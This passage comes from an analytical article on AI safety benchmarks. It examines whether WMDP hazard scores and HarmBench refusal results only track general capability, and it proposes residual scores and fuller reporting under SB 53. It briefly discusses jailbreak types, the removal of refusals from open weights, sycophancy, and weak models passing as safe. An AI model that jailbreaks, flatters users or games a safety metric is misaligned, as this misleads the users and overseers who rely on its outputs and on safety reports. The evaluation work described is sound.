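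Even as a competition it has a loophole, because a weak model gets a good inverted score without any safety work. A developer can therefore present a small or poorly trained model as a safe one. *SciTrust 2.0* came close to this when it took the lowest WMDP scores as a sign of reduced potential for misuse. Some early unlearning methods also improved the inverted score by making the model worse in general. Strictly speaking, this is not safetywashing, since the model's capability has not improved, so the verdict still holds, but a reader of a safety report would be misled.

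Hazard scores are only partly redundant with general capability. If hazard scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, capability leaves differences of about 6 points unexplained in biology, as calculated earlier. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for little of that, since a model with 75% accuracy on 1,273 questions has a standard error of only 1.2 points. Most of the remainder must come from lasting differences between models or from the particular benchmarks in the capability score. For WMDP chemistry, with a correlation of 0.811 and 408 questions, the unexplained part is about 7 points and the standard error at 65% accuracy is 2.4 points. In both subjects, hazard scores add some information beyond general capability, though part of it concerns how much ordinary science a model knows.

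Ren and colleagues use calibration to show how to isolate such a remainder. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with MMLU accuracy was 95.5%. The correlation was only 20.1% for a measure that kept just the calibration error.

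A hazard score splits in much the same way into the part that capability predicts and a residual, which corresponds to the calibration error. When the prediction comes from a straight line fitted to the reference models, the residual has no linear correlation with capability among those models. A developer therefore can't improve the residual just by making a model larger or smaller, at least as long as the straight line fits well.

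However, the residual is misleading without the hazard score. With the line 61 + 4 × capability, a strong model with a capability score of 4 and a hazard score of 70% has a residual of −7, while a weak model with a capability score of −4 and a hazard score of 45% has a residual of 0. The strong model has the better residual but contains far more knowledge that an attacker could use.

Ren and colleagues doubt that good habits alone will keep researchers controlling for general capability. Research on how image classifiers handle corrupted pictures once used metrics that did so, but follow-up work drifted back to ones that did not. The bias test BBQ has a set of questions that its creators clearly present as a control, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind has still reported results on that set as a safety metric. Researchers would probably ignore a residual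 in an appendix too, so it belongs next to the headline score.

### Knowledge and willingness

WMDP measures what a model knows, but most safety training changes what it is willing to do. Results from the biochemical category of HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, show how much knowledge and willingness can differ. Ren and colleagues scored the share of attempts to get harmful help that failed, so a negative correlation again means that stronger models look less safe.

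| Test | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −87.5% | −92.5% |
| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| HarmBench biochemical, direct request | −9.3% | −58.0% |
| HarmBench biochemical, human-written jailbreaks | −22.1% | −49.6% |
| HarmBench biochemical, jailbreaks refined by another model | −26.3% | −62.0% |
| HarmBench biochemical, optimised strings of characters | −14.1% | −55.8% |

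For direct requests to chat models, the rough 95% interval for the correlation with general capability runs from −0.47 to +0.32, so there may be no relation. A chat model's capability is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will answer a plain request for help with a biochemical weapon, though it is a good guide to whether the model knows the relevant science. The most likely reason is refusal training, because a weak model can learn to refuse as well as a strong one. Refusal training also seems to have weakened the link for cybercrime requests.

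Among base models, which have had no such training, the interval for direct requests is about −0.79 to −0.25. The relation is still looser than for WMDP. This may be because a base model can continue the text instead of answering, and because an answer has to be written out and judged.

Among chat models, the three kinds of jailbreak give slightly stronger correlations than direct requests. One would expect this if jailbreaks remove some refusals and expose the knowledge behind them, but differences of 5 to 17 points are well within the noise for 26 models.

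The division between knowledge and willingness is useful but doesn't always hold. Ren and colleagues' results on ethics tests seemed to fit it at first. A test of whether models recognise moral considerations had a correlation of 82.2% with capability, and a test of how models behave in text adventure games had one of −49.9%. But sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, is also a matter of behaviour, and its correlation was −66.8%. Ren and colleagues advise against trusting any such distinction without measuring it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have one.

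A refusal rate supports claims about what users will get from the model as the developer serves it, but not about what the model could provide to someone who removes the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b for its own worst-case tests. A hazard score is informative about the model with refusals removed, but is almost no evidence of what users will get from the served version.

### Reporting the numbers

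Careless wording now carries some legal risk. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith. The release report it requires from large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could meet the needs of a reader who wants to know what a hazard score means with four additions:

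1. Give the hazard score and the capability score together, from the same version of the model in the same mode. State the number of questions, the margin of error and the way the model gave its answers.
2. Give the residual hazard score, list the reference models behind it, and state how far those models usually fall from the line. Repeat the calculation with a test of ordinary biology, chemistry or programming in place of the capability score.
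3. Give results with safeguards off and on. Use the knowledge and skill tests with safeguards off, and use harmful requests, both plain and with jailbreaks, with safeguards on.
4. Beside each number, write the sentence that it supports.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a capability score of 3 and a biology hazard score of 60%, 13 points below its predicted score of 73%. Ordinary models typically fall within 6 points of their predicted scores. The table gives figures for the other steps in this example.

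| Measurement | Result | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 3 | The model is stronger than most of the reference group. | The model is more dangerous than they are. |
| Hazard score, safeguards off | 60% | The model answers 60% of these questions correctly. | The model can't help an attacker. |
| Residual against general capability | −13 points | The model knows less of this material than is usual at its level. | The developer has removed dangerous knowledge. |
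| Residual against ordinary biology | −3 points | Most of the shortfall extends to biology in general. | The model's knowledge is safe in other fields. |
| Harmful requests refused, safeguards on | 97% plain, 70% with jailbreaks | Most users who ask outright will get a refusal. | The model lacks the knowledge to answer. |

The third row's residual of −13 is more than twice the usual scatter and looks like the result of filtering, but the fourth row's residual of −3 against ordinary biology suggests that the model is merely weak in biology as a whole. If the developer had filtered out only hazardous material, both residuals would be strongly negative.

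Outside researchers can rarely fill in every row, since few of them get access to a version without safeguards. A reader who has only the hazard score can still use the model's general benchmark results to check whether the score is unusual for a model of that strength. The last row can also go out of date sooner than the others. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, anyone with modest resources can train the refusals away, and the 97% will no longer describe what people can get from the model.
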